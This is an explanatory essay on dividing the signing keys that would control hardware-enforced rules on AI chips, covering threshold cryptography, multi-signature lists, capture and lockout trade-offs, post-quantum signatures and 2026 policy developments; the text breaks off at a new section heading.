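# Threshold signing and two-person rules for the domestic control of AI chip policy keys

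## What AI chip policy keys are and what their holder could do

An AI chip policy key is a private key used to sign new rules for an AI chip or permission for it to keep running, which the chip accepts only with that signature. Researchers have proposed using such keys to regulate the large data centres where companies train and run advanced AI systems. The chips would leave the factory with hardware that enforces a set of rules, and whoever held the key could later change those rules on machines that other people own.

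Threshold signing and two-person rules are ways to keep any one person from controlling such a key. In threshold signing, several people or bodies each hold a share of the key, and a minimum number of them must take part to produce a signature. Under a two-person rule, no one may be alone with a critical item or able to act on it without a second qualified person. Similar arrangements already protect nuclear weapons and the key that secures the internet's naming system. The domestic question for AI chips is whether a state could divide the policy key among its agencies, courts and legislators so that no president, ministry or party could seize control of the country's chips alone. No known AI chip has a policy key split in this way, so most of the evidence comes from other systems.

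### Signatures, enclosures and expiry dates

A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. To sign a file, the signer's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from that exact file and that private key. Changing even one character of the file makes the check fail, and for a sound scheme nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key. Phones and computers already use this check to refuse firmware, the low-level code that runs their hardware, unless the manufacturer has signed it. The check proves only that somebody used the private key, not that they had the right to use it or acted freely.

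The plan to put a check like this on AI chips is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could read the data and instructions passing in and out, check signatures, and block work that broke the rules. For instance, it might cap the computation used to train one model or require a licence for very large training runs.

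The enclosure protects this arrangement from the chip's owner. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a wipe of the secrets inside and, optionally, blow microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep the circuits that do this separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set them off remotely. The holder of a policy key could therefore stop a chip from working but could not trigger its destruction.

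In one configuration of FlexHEG, the guarantee processor only produces trustworthy records of what a chip has done, which the owner may show to a regulator. This version needs no policy key, and Petrie and colleagues argue that it gives states no coercive power they did not already have. The danger of capture arises when the processor also enforces rules that someone else can rewrite.

A policy update, meaning signed firmware or settings that change the rules, has no effect if the owner declines to install it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) addresses this with licences that expire. The signers issue an operating licence, a signed permission with an end date and a minimum firmware version. The owner can carry it to the chip by any channel, so even a machine with no internet connection can receive one. The guarantee processor checks the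 signature, consults its own clock and compares its firmware version with the minimum. It blocks the chip if the chip has run too long without a fresh licence or its firmware is too old. Firmware could also have its own expiry date. The paper gives three months as an example for both the licence and the firmware.

Expiry is more reliable than a command to stop, though less simple, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. Blocking a renewal would only hasten the shutdown. For this reason Petrie and colleagues call non-renewal the only reliable form of remote off-switch. The length of the licence determines how soon a new rule can be enforced. With three-month licences an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months, while very short ones burden every operator with frequent renewals.

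### What a faction could do with the keys

Petrie and Aarne's sample code for the approval step hashes the proposed firmware, counts valid signatures from different authorized signers, and accepts the update once the count reaches a set number. It does not check what the firmware does. A faction with enough signatures can therefore install any rule its programmers can write, and any limits on what the rules contain have to come from the signers or another part of the chip.

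The most obvious abuse is to deny licences to rivals. A rule would generally apply to everyone, so it is poorly suited to targeting one company, university or regional government. A licence, by contrast, can name a particular device or owner, and where general use of the chip depends on a licence, Petrie and colleagues describe the requirement as "effectively a remote off-switch". The cut-off would be gradual. If renewal dates were spread evenly over a three-month cycle, about a third of the targeted chips would stop in the first month and the last of them at the end of the third. That delay gives a court some time to act, though a faction that could also issue updates could shorten it, because the update interval is programmable.

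The same faction could exempt its own chips, either with generous licences or with a rule that makes an exception for listed devices. Outsiders might not notice a secret exemption in a data centre for a long time. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is easy to prove something was signed once someone produces the signature, but proving that a signer has *not* signed something would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key.

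Surveillance is hard to rule out. The guarantee processor already sees the chip's traffic, so a new rule could make the chip refuse to work unless its owner sent logs to an authority. David Dalrymple, who devised the original flexHEG concept, wanted the first set of rules to forbid later rules like this. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions most likely could not enforce such a ban. Engineers would need a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor" or "phoning home", and beneath it a layer of firmware that contained no mistakes and that nobody could ever update. Even if the technology existed, they add, there is little guarantee that the people with power over the rules would choose to limit that power.

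An update can also change who approves later updates. This may be the most dangerous power, because a faction that gathered enough signatures once could remove the other signers and never need them again. Designers could require a larger majority for such changes, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for whole-system updates. They could also fix the list of signers in the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes a separate design by Petrie that spreads thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip and stores the public keys in read-only memory. This would prevent a faction from rewriting the keys, but it would also prevent a legitimate government from replacing a key after a thief had copied the matching private key.

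Finally, a faction could let all the licences expire without signing anything, by making sure that too few others could sign renewals. Every chip under the scheme would slow down or stop as its licence ran out, giving a relative advantage to any group with access to older or unregulated chips. Threatening to do this might be enough to extract concessions.

These abuses rely on two separate powers, signing and refusing to sign. To impose a rule or grant a secret exemption, a faction needs enough cooperating signers to produce a valid new signature. It can withhold a renewal if enough signers refuse, so when five of seven must agree, three can block it. Dividing a key more widely tends to make it harder to impose rules and easier to block renewals. The signing rule, which defines which combinations of signers can authorize what, has to account for both effects. It could also set a high bar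 for new rules and a lower one for routine renewals.

Another protection against withheld renewals is what Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. When a licence lapsed, the chip would fall back to a fixed set of permitted uses, such as work on small clusters or running particular models that authorities had signed as safe. Because the baseline is meant to be irrevocable, nobody could reliably force owners to repair a flaw in it. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should permit. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline leaves little for licences to control, and a meagre one is almost the same as having none. A baseline would protect a small laboratory better than a company whose business needs a hundred thousand chips working together.

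A key holder's power also has physical limits. An owner with the right equipment may defeat the check, for instance by disturbing the chip's voltage as it verifies a signature, and some chips will always be outside the scheme. Still, Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global regime of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main remedy is to require approval from several major states, which makes it hard for any one of them to use the rules for its own political ends. This remedy is weaker within a single country, where the signers are paid by the same treasury, are subject to the same police force and may owe their posts to the same party. The designer therefore has to create their independence rather than assume it.

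### Capture, collusion and the right to sign

Capture means that one faction has gained the power to issue updates or licences for its own ends. A faction could steal keys or fill the signing posts with loyalists, but collusion and coercion matter most when a key is divided. Collusion is an agreement among signers to misuse their joint power, whether from shared interest or for a bribe. Coercion is the use of threats, dismissal, prosecution or legal orders to make signers sign or refuse. The two need different remedies because colluding signers want the outcome, whereas coerced signers would resist if they safely could and might welcome a rule that let them refuse in secret.

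Lockout is the opposite failure, in which too few signers are able or willing to sign and nothing can be authorized. Deaths, lost hardware or a budget dispute that closes an office could cause it without anyone intending it, and a faction can also cause it on purpose. If the chips depend on licences that expire, a lockout becomes a shutdown within months.

Legal authority to sign with a policy key is separate from the physical ability to do so. A minister who has lawfully taken office but has not yet received a key share has the authority but not the ability. A dismissed official who kept a working share can still sign, and a chip would still count the signature. A statute might forbid any update without a judge's consent, but the chip will run the update without it unless the judge holds a share that the chip requires. The law can act on the people who hold shares, through injunctions, dismissals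 and prison terms, but it affects what the chip runs only if those people comply.

A similar idea appears in *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026), which proposes a way for people affected by a deployed AI agent to decide whether it may keep running. Verified participants contribute a special currency for or against the agent. A formula adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so many small contributions can outweigh a larger single one. In the paper's example, five supporters who give 4 units each together score 100, while one objector who gives 36 units scores 36, so the agent keeps running. The decision takes effect as a signed licence that states the model, a compute budget and an expiry date.

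Chandra and colleagues observe that whoever holds the licence-signing key "is the governance authority", and that custody of the key is a basic trust assumption rather than an implementation detail. In their example, if the custodian refused to sign after the supporters had won by 100 to 36, the agent would halt when its old licence ran out. The agent would run if the custodian signed after a lost vote. They mention a threshold of stakeholder representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent as possible custodians, but since they treat custody as an assumption, their argument is no evidence that any of these would behave well. The argument also concerns only practical authority, and a court might still hold that the custodian had acted unlawfully. For the purposes of capture, though, practical authority matters first, because the custodian would control the chips while the court deliberated.

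### Where things stood in December 2026

Split policy keys remained a proposal. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and placed on-chip metering, the category that includes flexHEG, under "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and that it would take four more years for the chips to become widespread enough. Petrie and Aarne do mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it measures power use rather than enforcing signed rules.

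A cruder version could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might make existing AI chips require occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. If a chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, that private company already holds the closest thing to a policy key, its firmware signing key.

The United States Congress was moving towards something weaker. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster wanted regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for keeping chips without a valid export licence from booting. The rule on booting would have come close to an operating licence, but the Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, concentrates on tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department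 up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must be able to reliably verify whether somebody has diverted the chips illegally, and periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would qualify.

The tougher option is a chip that signals its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

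On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and describes one of the measures, the Chip Security Act, as a mandate for location tracking or inventory monitoring. Another would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip export licences. These are legal permissions to ship a chip, unlike the signed operating licences that a chip itself would check.

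On 30 November, Nvidia took a similar step on its own initiative, announcing that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. At the time of the announcement, it covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

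Tracking can tell an auditor where a chip is, and a government may punish the owner based on that, but unlike an updatable policy key, it gives nobody a signature that changes what the chip will run. The technical difference is smaller than the legal one, however. Petrie and colleagues describe, for example, a chip that enters a restricted mode unless it can confirm its position by exchanging signals with a trusted landmark, a computer at a known place. If those signals identified the chip, whoever ran the landmarks could restrict it by declining to answer.

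## What threshold cryptography guarantees and what it assumes

Cryptographers had solved the basic problem of dividing a key by 1979. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that can be opened only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead encodes the secret in a polynomial curve and gives each person one point on it.

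The simplest case uses a straight line. Two points fix a line, but many lines run through a single point. To share a secret so that any two of three people can recover it, a dealer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person a different point elsewhere on the line. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so values wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 17, for instance, 19 becomes 2.

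Suppose the secret is 7, the dealer picks a slope of 4 at random, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The line is f(x) = 7 + 4x, and the three key shares are its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 2 (19 − 17). The holders of shares 1 and 3 can together recover the secret. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line changes from 11 to 2, a difference of −9, which equals 8 modulo 17. Dividing 8 by the two steps gives a slope of 4, and subtracting 4 from 11 gives the secret, 7.

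They could also multiply each share by a weight and add the results. The weights depend only on which shares are present. For shares 1 and 3, the weights are 10 and 8, so the sum is 10 × 11 + 8 × 2 = 126, which is 7 modulo 17. Threshold signing relies on these weights.

Someone who holds only share 1 knows that the line passes through 11 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 11, and if the secret were 1, it would be 10. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, and since the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because the share contains no information about the secret. Most cryptography, including the signatures themselves, is secure only in the weaker sense that nobody knows a fast enough way to break it.

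For a threshold of k, the dealer uses a curve whose equation has powers of x up to k − 1, and k − 1 shares again reveal nothing about the secret. Real systems replace 17 with a prime of about 75 digits.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir's paper gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the signing key. A signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys its temporary copy. Shamir argued that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secrets.

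If the signers combine their shares on one machine to sign, the key is split only between signings. The machine holds the whole key while it signs, and a technician who has altered its software can keep a copy at the first signing. With a copy of a policy key, the technician could then sign updates alone, and the chips would accept them because the signatures would be genuine.

Threshold signing avoids rebuilding the key. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a threshold scheme as a joint computation that does the work of an ordinary algorithm without combining the private key in any one place.

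The key must also start out divided, because a dealer who creates it and hands out the shares has held all of it. In distributed key generation, each signer picks a secret line and sends every other signer the line's value at that signer's number. Each signer then adds up the values for their own number, including the one from their own line. If three signers choose 2 + x, 10 + 5x and 12 + 15x, signer 1 has 3, 15 and 10, which add up to 11 modulo 17. Signers 2 and 3 get 15 and 2. These are the shares from the earlier example, but nobody has computed the secret, 7, which is the sum of 2, 10 and 12 modulo 17. In practice, the signers also publish check values so that they can catch anyone who sends inconsistent numbers.

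The signers can compute the matching public key without learning the private key, but someone then has to install the public key in the chips. If a factory installed a different public key, whoever held the corresponding private key would control the chips, however carefully the signers guarded their shares.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies FROST, a threshold scheme for producing Schnorr signatures, for the Internet Research Task Force. With a single signer, the private key of a Schnorr signature is a number s, and the public key is PK = s·G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing PK from s is easy, but recovering s from PK is infeasible for ordinary computers if the curve is sound.

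To sign a message, the signer picks a random number r, called a nonce, to be used only once, and computes R = r·G. The signer hashes R, PK and the message together to get a number c, called the challenge, then computes z = r + c·s and publishes R and z as the signature. Anyone can check that z·G = R + c·PK. The nonce hides the private key, because z alone is consistent with any value of s.

FROST splits this calculation into two rounds:

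1. Each participating signer i picks two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends their public counterparts, dᵢ·G and eᵢ·G, to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full set of public counterparts. Each signer hashes these to get the challenge c and a personal "binding factor" ρᵢ, and returns a partial signature.

With sᵢ for the signer's key share and λᵢ for its weight, the partial signature is

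zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + c·λᵢ·sᵢ

and the coordinator adds the partial signatures together:

z = Σzᵢ = r + c·s, where r = Σ(dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ)

The sum works because the weighted shares λᵢ·sᵢ add up to s, just as 10 × 11 and 8 × 2 added up to 7 modulo 17. Suppose signers 1 and 3 have combined nonces of 5 and 6, and the challenge is 3. Signer 1 sends 5 + 3 × 10 × 11, which is 12 modulo 17, and signer 3 sends 6 + 3 × 8 × 2, which is 3, for a total of 15. A lone signer with the key 7 and the nonce 11 would have computed 11 + 3 × 7 = 32, which is also 15 modulo 17. The chip runs the same check in both cases, so it needs no special software.

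The binding factor ties each signer's nonces to one message and one group of signers. Without it, an attacker who ran many signing sessions at once could combine pieces from those sessions into a forgery. Some earlier schemes had this weakness. Signers must also use fresh nonces every time. If a signer reuses them, an observer can solve simultaneous equations for that signer's key share.

Connolly and colleagues state that FROST is not robust, meaning that a signing attempt fails if any chosen participant sends a bad partial signature or drops out. The coordinator can test each partial signature to find the bad one and start again without that signer, if enough others remain. The coordinator decides who takes part and what message they receive, but cannot forge a signature without the signers. Connolly and colleagues also allow for versions with no coordinator.

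### One signature or a list of them

A state could divide control without threshold cryptography by giving each signer an ordinary private key and having the chip count the signatures. Petrie and Aarne take this approach in their sample code for flexHEG.

Their function hashes the firmware file and goes through a batch of signatures one at a time, each labelled with a signer's name. It skips a signature if the name is not in its table of authorized signers or has already been counted, and otherwise checks the signature against that signer's public key in the table. It returns "true" as soon as signatures from k different signers have passed and "false" if the signatures run out first.

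The loop continues past invalid signatures, so nobody can block an update by adding them to the batch. But the duplicate check compares names, not keys, so an agency listed in the table under two names with the same key would count twice. The hash covers only the firmware, so an old, flawed version with valid signatures would always pass this check. Another mechanism has to reject version numbers lower than the current one. Because the table and k are inputs, an attacker who can rewrite the memory that stores them does not need any signatures.

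Accountability is the main political difference between such a multi-signature list and a threshold signature. The list identifies the people who approved an update, and a court or newspaper can check it years later. A missing name does not prove a refusal, because whoever gathers the signatures may stop at k. A FROST signature looks the same whichever group produced it. The coordinator can keep the partial signatures as a record, but the chip receives only their sum, and a coordinator who wants to hide who signed can delete them. Anonymity may protect a signer from reprisals, while a visible signature also lets a briber confirm that the signer approved the update.

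Replacing a signer is harder with a list than with a threshold key. A list requires a new table in every chip, which takes time and is impossible if the table is in read-only memory. With a threshold key, the signers redistribute the shares and the public key in the chip stays the same. However, this also lets k share holders pass control to a new group without any visible change to the chips, whereas a change to a list would appear in a signed update that outsiders could read.

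A list of separate signatures makes it easier to require fewer signers for routine renewals than for new rules, because the chip's code can check for a different number in each case. Madaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out that existing threshold schemes fix the number of signers required when the key is created. A state that wanted two thresholds would normally need two keys and a chip programmed to require the right one for each purpose.

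A threshold signature is smaller than a set of separate signatures, though this matters little for AI chips. A FROST signature on a common curve takes 64 bytes, while five separate signatures take 320. Even if post-quantum signatures raised the total for five to about 17 kilobytes, a data centre could easily handle that. Size could matter in the design that spreads thousands of tiny licence-checking blocks across a chip.

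Under a list, a judge can study an update for a week and sign it alone on a disconnected computer. FROST participants must instead exchange messages, and each must store secret nonces between the rounds.

The list seems the better default for a domestic scheme because it lets the public see which institutions approved a rule and uses ordinary cryptography. Threshold signing is more useful where the chip can hold only one permanent key, or within a single institution that wants to protect its signature from a rogue employee.

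### Rules that combine institutions

A plain count treats all signers alike. If three agencies and two courts hold keys, and a statute requires approval from two agencies and one court, a three-of-five count would let the three agencies act without any court. With a list, a few lines of code can fix this by counting agencies and courts separately and checking that each group meets its minimum. Petrie and Aarne note that the approval logic can be as complex as the designers need.

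Secret sharing can express the same rule by dividing the key twice. The signers split 7 into two random parts that add up to it, such as 3 and 4. The agencies share the 3 so that any two of them can recover it, and each court holds a copy of the 4. This split enforces AND because neither part alone reveals anything about the total. For OR, each alternative group gets its own way to recover the same number, as each court does here with its copy of the 4.

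Shamir suggested giving important people more shares. If three shares are needed to sign, and a company's president holds three, each vice-president two and each executive one, the president can sign alone and a vice-president needs one other person. But extra shares cannot enforce the rule about agencies and courts. Two agencies and a court must reach the threshold while three agencies must not, so a court needs more shares than an agency. One agency and two courts must also fall short, which contradicts this because it requires an agency to have more shares than a court.

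Repeated splitting can handle any rule under which adding a signer never invalidates an approval, although complicated rules may require very many shares. It cannot handle a rule such as "valid unless a court objects". A list cannot reliably handle that rule either, because the chip's owner could withhold the objection. A court can reliably veto updates only if the chip requires the court's signature.

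FROST as published supports only a simple threshold, where any large enough group of signers can sign, whoever they are. A practical compromise would be to give the agencies one threshold key and the courts another, and have the chip require both signatures. The public would see that the courts had agreed but not which judge took part, and each institution could replace its own signers without changing the chips.

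### When office-holders change

Agency heads resign and judges retire, so their shares have to pass to successors. Shamir observed that a new curve starting from the same point gives the holders new shares without changing the secret. The holders can create these shares without a dealer. In the three-person example, the signers jointly create shares of zero, on a random line such as 5x, and add them to the old shares. The line becomes 7 + 9x, so the secret is still 7, but the shares change from 11, 15 and 2 to 16, 8 and 0.

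Changing the shares protects against an attacker who steals them slowly. Someone who took share 1 before the change and share 3 after it would have the values 11 and 0. Combining these with the usual weights gives 8, which is not the secret and provides no information about it.

Resharing gives shares of the same key to a new group of people, and can also change k or n. To do this, k of the old holders each split their share among the new group, using a fresh random curve. Each new holder multiplies every piece they receive by the weight of the old holder who sent it, then adds the results to get their share. Again, nobody rebuilds the key. Because resharing needs k willing old holders, it cannot help a state that has fewer than k shares left.

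Resharing does not cancel the old shares. The private key does not change, so k shares from the previous set still produce signatures that every chip accepts. If three former officials from a three-of-five arrangement kept copies of their shares, they could still sign policy updates. According to Shamir, a departing executive's piece is gone only when even the executive cannot access it.

Nobody can prove that they have no copy of a number. The best available protection is to generate and store each share in tamper-resistant hardware that never exports it, and to destroy the hardware in front of witnesses. With a multi-signature list, the state depends less on a former official's honesty, because deleting the official's public key from the list makes the matching private key useless once the chips install the change. The equivalent for a threshold key is to retire the whole key and install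 a new public key, which gives up the convenience of resharing.

### Signatures for chips that last for years

All these arrangements assume that nobody can work out a private key from its public key. A large enough quantum computer could do so for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most common kinds, and FROST relies on elliptic curves. An attacker with such a machine would not need the help of any signer, however many shares the key was split into. Requiring k separate elliptic-curve signatures instead would only make the attacker repeat the calculation k times.

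The code that makes the first signature check on a chip is often in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, and Bootlin's *The NIST’s new plan for digital signatures* explains that such code cannot be updated on existing devices to follow new recommendations. A chip may still be in service when large quantum computers arrive, even if they are years away.

The official timetable has tightened. In October 2026 NIST published its final plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which includes code signing among the uses that must migrate. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged a faster move, warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure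 later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies withheld their methods and named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether any signature scheme is affected. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they brought their own migration forward to the first half of 2027. It would be unwise to design a policy key today that relies on RSA or elliptic curves alone for a chip's whole working life.

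Newer schemes can fail as well. In July 2026, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). No production system was affected. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) adds that the attack recovers keys, which let the attacker sign chosen messages, and that it takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK.

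One response is to make algorithms replaceable in the field, which NIST calls crypto agility. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged this on 2 December. On an AI chip this ability is a danger, since an update that replaces the signature check can install one that a faction controls. Such an update would need at least as many approvals as a change of signers. Another option is to build two unrelated checks into the chip and require both, so that a forger has to break both kinds of mathematics.

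The main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, is awkward to split among several signers. An ML-DSA signer computes a candidate signature. If certain values are too large, the signer discards it and tries again, because publishing it could leak part of the key. A lone signer can do this quickly and in private, but a group has to run the check, which depends on the secret key, without any member learning that key.

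*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes the trade-offs in earlier schemes. One hides the secret under heavy random noise and produces signatures of about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the standard size. Others produce signatures in formats that a standard verifier rejects. For thresholds between 9 and 32, no earlier scheme combined standard signatures with a practical success rate. That gap would not affect a state with fewer than nine signers, but the state would still face slow protocols or other restrictions.

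A threshold scheme can also limit which signing rules are possible. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presents a scheme whose signatures pass an unmodified ML-DSA check. One version needs a single online round but relies on a trusted secure processor. The other needs two rounds and no such processor, but it requires at least 2k − 1 share holders, where k is the number of approvals needed to sign. That version can't support a five-of-seven rule, because five approvals require at least nine holders.

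Each TALUS signature also leaks a little information about the key, so Kao and Chang require a new key after about 16,000 signatures. That limit is ample for policy updates but too low for issuing individual licences at scale. If 100,000 chips each needed a separate licence every three months, the key would reach its limit in about two weeks. The replacement would have a different public key, which a chip with a fixed public key could not accept. Signing one list that covered many devices would avoid this.

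NIST has begun to compare such schemes but has not standardized any. It published its call for threshold schemes in January 2026, and by October teams had presented 60 proposals in three rounds of previews. According to NIST, these include FROST, three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS), and a threshold version of HAWK whose write-up is dated after the attack. Full submissions come next, followed by public analysis. Threshold versions of an existing standard must produce signatures that the standard's ordinary check accepts. A manufacturer could therefore build a standard ML-DSA check into its chips now, and the signers could decide later whether to split the key.

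Lists do not depend on this process, because each signer can use a standard post-quantum key. Different institutions can also use different algorithms. Ordinary code signing is already moving to post-quantum algorithms, and Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* gives 2027 as the year Windows will switch.

*Establishing a Firmware Signing Framework for CRA Compliance*, from the security vendor Encryption Consulting, reports that the NSA's rules for firmware currently favour two hash-based signature schemes, LMS and XMSS. Both use a supply of one-time keys, and the signer must record which have been used, because using one twice may enable a forgery. A single office can keep this record itself, but signers who shared an LMS or XMSS key would have to agree on the record every time they signed, which is another practical reason to prefer separate signatures.

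### What the theorem covers

The central guarantee of threshold signing is unforgeability. In Kao and Chang's definition, which follows the usual pattern, an attacker chooses up to k − 1 of the n signers in advance and takes complete control of them. The attacker reads their shares, sees every message they receive, and can have the honest signers take part in signing files of the attacker's choice. The scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can then produce a valid signature on a file that the honest signers never helped to sign, except with negligible probability. The standard definition sets no fixed limit on the number of signing sessions, but TALUS's security guarantee covers only a set number.

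Fewer than k corrupted signers cannot forge a signature, even if they cheat during the protocol as well as leak their shares. This guarantee depends on sound mathematics, honest key generation and good random numbers. It also assumes that the attacker chooses which signers to corrupt in advance, whereas a real faction would watch the signers at work and approach the ones who seemed easiest to win over. Security against an attacker who chooses targets along the way is harder to prove, and Kao and Chang leave it open for TALUS. NIST's call requires a proof of security against signers who actively cheat, but accepts a technical argument for security against this more flexible attacker.

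The theorem gives no protection once k signers are corrupted, and it does not establish whether the signers are independent. If one minister can dismiss and replace four of seven share holders, the formal threshold is still four people, but a faction needs to control only the minister to reach it.

The theorem also holds regardless of why an honest signer took part. A signature does not count as a forgery if the signer helped produce it under threat, after misreading the file, or while trusting a screen that displayed the wrong one. Mathematically, the signer approves a hash, which no human can read. Connolly and colleagues leave it to each application to check that a message is acceptable before anyone signs.

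The theorem also does not cover the chip. It assumes that the device holds the right public key and runs the signature check correctly, so a programming error that skips the check removes the protection, however many signers are honest. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting guarantee processors from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and compare their answers; three processors could settle disagreements by vote. They also warn that extra processors may make sabotage easier, since someone might use a single compromised one to disrupt the chip.

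## How different signing rules trade capture against lockout

Threshold cryptography works equally well with any required number of signers, so designers must choose that number on political and arithmetic grounds. Requiring more signers makes capture harder but lockout easier.

If any k of n signers can approve an update, a faction needs k cooperating signers to capture the key. It needs n − k + 1 signers to block an update, because their refusal leaves only k − 1 others, one fewer than approval requires.

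The number of signers needed to capture the key and the number needed to block its use always add up to one more than the size of the group. With nine signers, a state can choose a rule that takes five to capture and five to block, or seven and three, or nine and one. Only a larger group raises both numbers. For example, requiring eight of 15 signatures means it takes eight signers to capture the key and eight to block its use. But each extra signer is another person to vet, protect and eventually replace.

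### Nine signers in three branches

A state could give separate keys to three agency officials, three judges and three legislators. Under Rule A, any five of the nine could approve an update. Under Rule B, an update would need two of the three signers in each branch, so at least six signatures in all.

Suppose first that each signer has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. Capture under Rule A requires at least five corrupt signers out of nine:

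- exactly five: 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ = 0.000827
- exactly six: 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ = 0.000061
- seven or more: 0.000003

The total is about 0.00089, or one chance in 1,100. Here 126 and 84 are the numbers of ways to pick five and six people from nine. Under Rule B, a faction needs at least two of the three signers in every branch. The chance that at least two signers in one branch are corrupt is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, and the chance that this happens in all three branches is 0.028³, or about 0.000022.

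Now suppose that the signers are honest but each has a 10% chance of being unavailable. Rule A causes a lockout when five or more are missing, which has probability 0.00089, as before. Under Rule B, each branch can act with probability 1 − 0.028 = 0.972. All three can act with probability 0.972³ = 0.918, so the chance of lockout is 0.082. Compared with Rule A, Rule B makes capture about 40 times less likely and lockout about 90 times more likely.

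| Signing rule | Fewest signers who can capture | Fewest signers who can block | Chance of capture | Chance of lockout | Can two whole branches capture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A (any 5 of 9) | 5 | 5 | 0.00089 | 0.00089 | Yes |
| Any 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.000003 | 0.053 | No |
| All 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.61 | No |
| Rule B (2 of 3 in each branch) | 6 | 2 in the same branch | 0.000022 | 0.082 | No |

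On these figures, which assume that signers are independent, a plain seven-of-nine rule is better than Rule B against both capture and lockout. The case for Rule B depends on signers being captured in groups. If one party controls every agency official and every legislator, it has six signers, one more than Rule A requires. Under seven of nine it still needs one of the three judges, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Under Rule B it needs two judges, and the chance that at least two are corrupt is 2.8%.

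However, Rule B concentrates the power to block updates, since two agency officials can stop any update and the same minister may be able to dismiss both.

The lockout figures are for a single attempt. If licences needed renewal four times a year and signers had only one day to renew them each time, Rule B would have a 29% chance of failing at least once a year, against 0.4% for Rule A. In practice, signers could try again for weeks before a licence ran out. Retrying helps a great deal when signers are ill or travelling, but not when a signer has decided to refuse.

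A simple majority threshold can also let one party control signing. *Governable AI* (2025), which proposes a module that checks an AI system's commands against signed rules, likens approval by M of N signers to a vote by a parliamentary majority. If each of a parliament's 101 members held one key and any 51 could sign, a governing party with 51 disciplined members could approve any rule it liked without corrupting anyone.

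### Rules written for states, applied inside one

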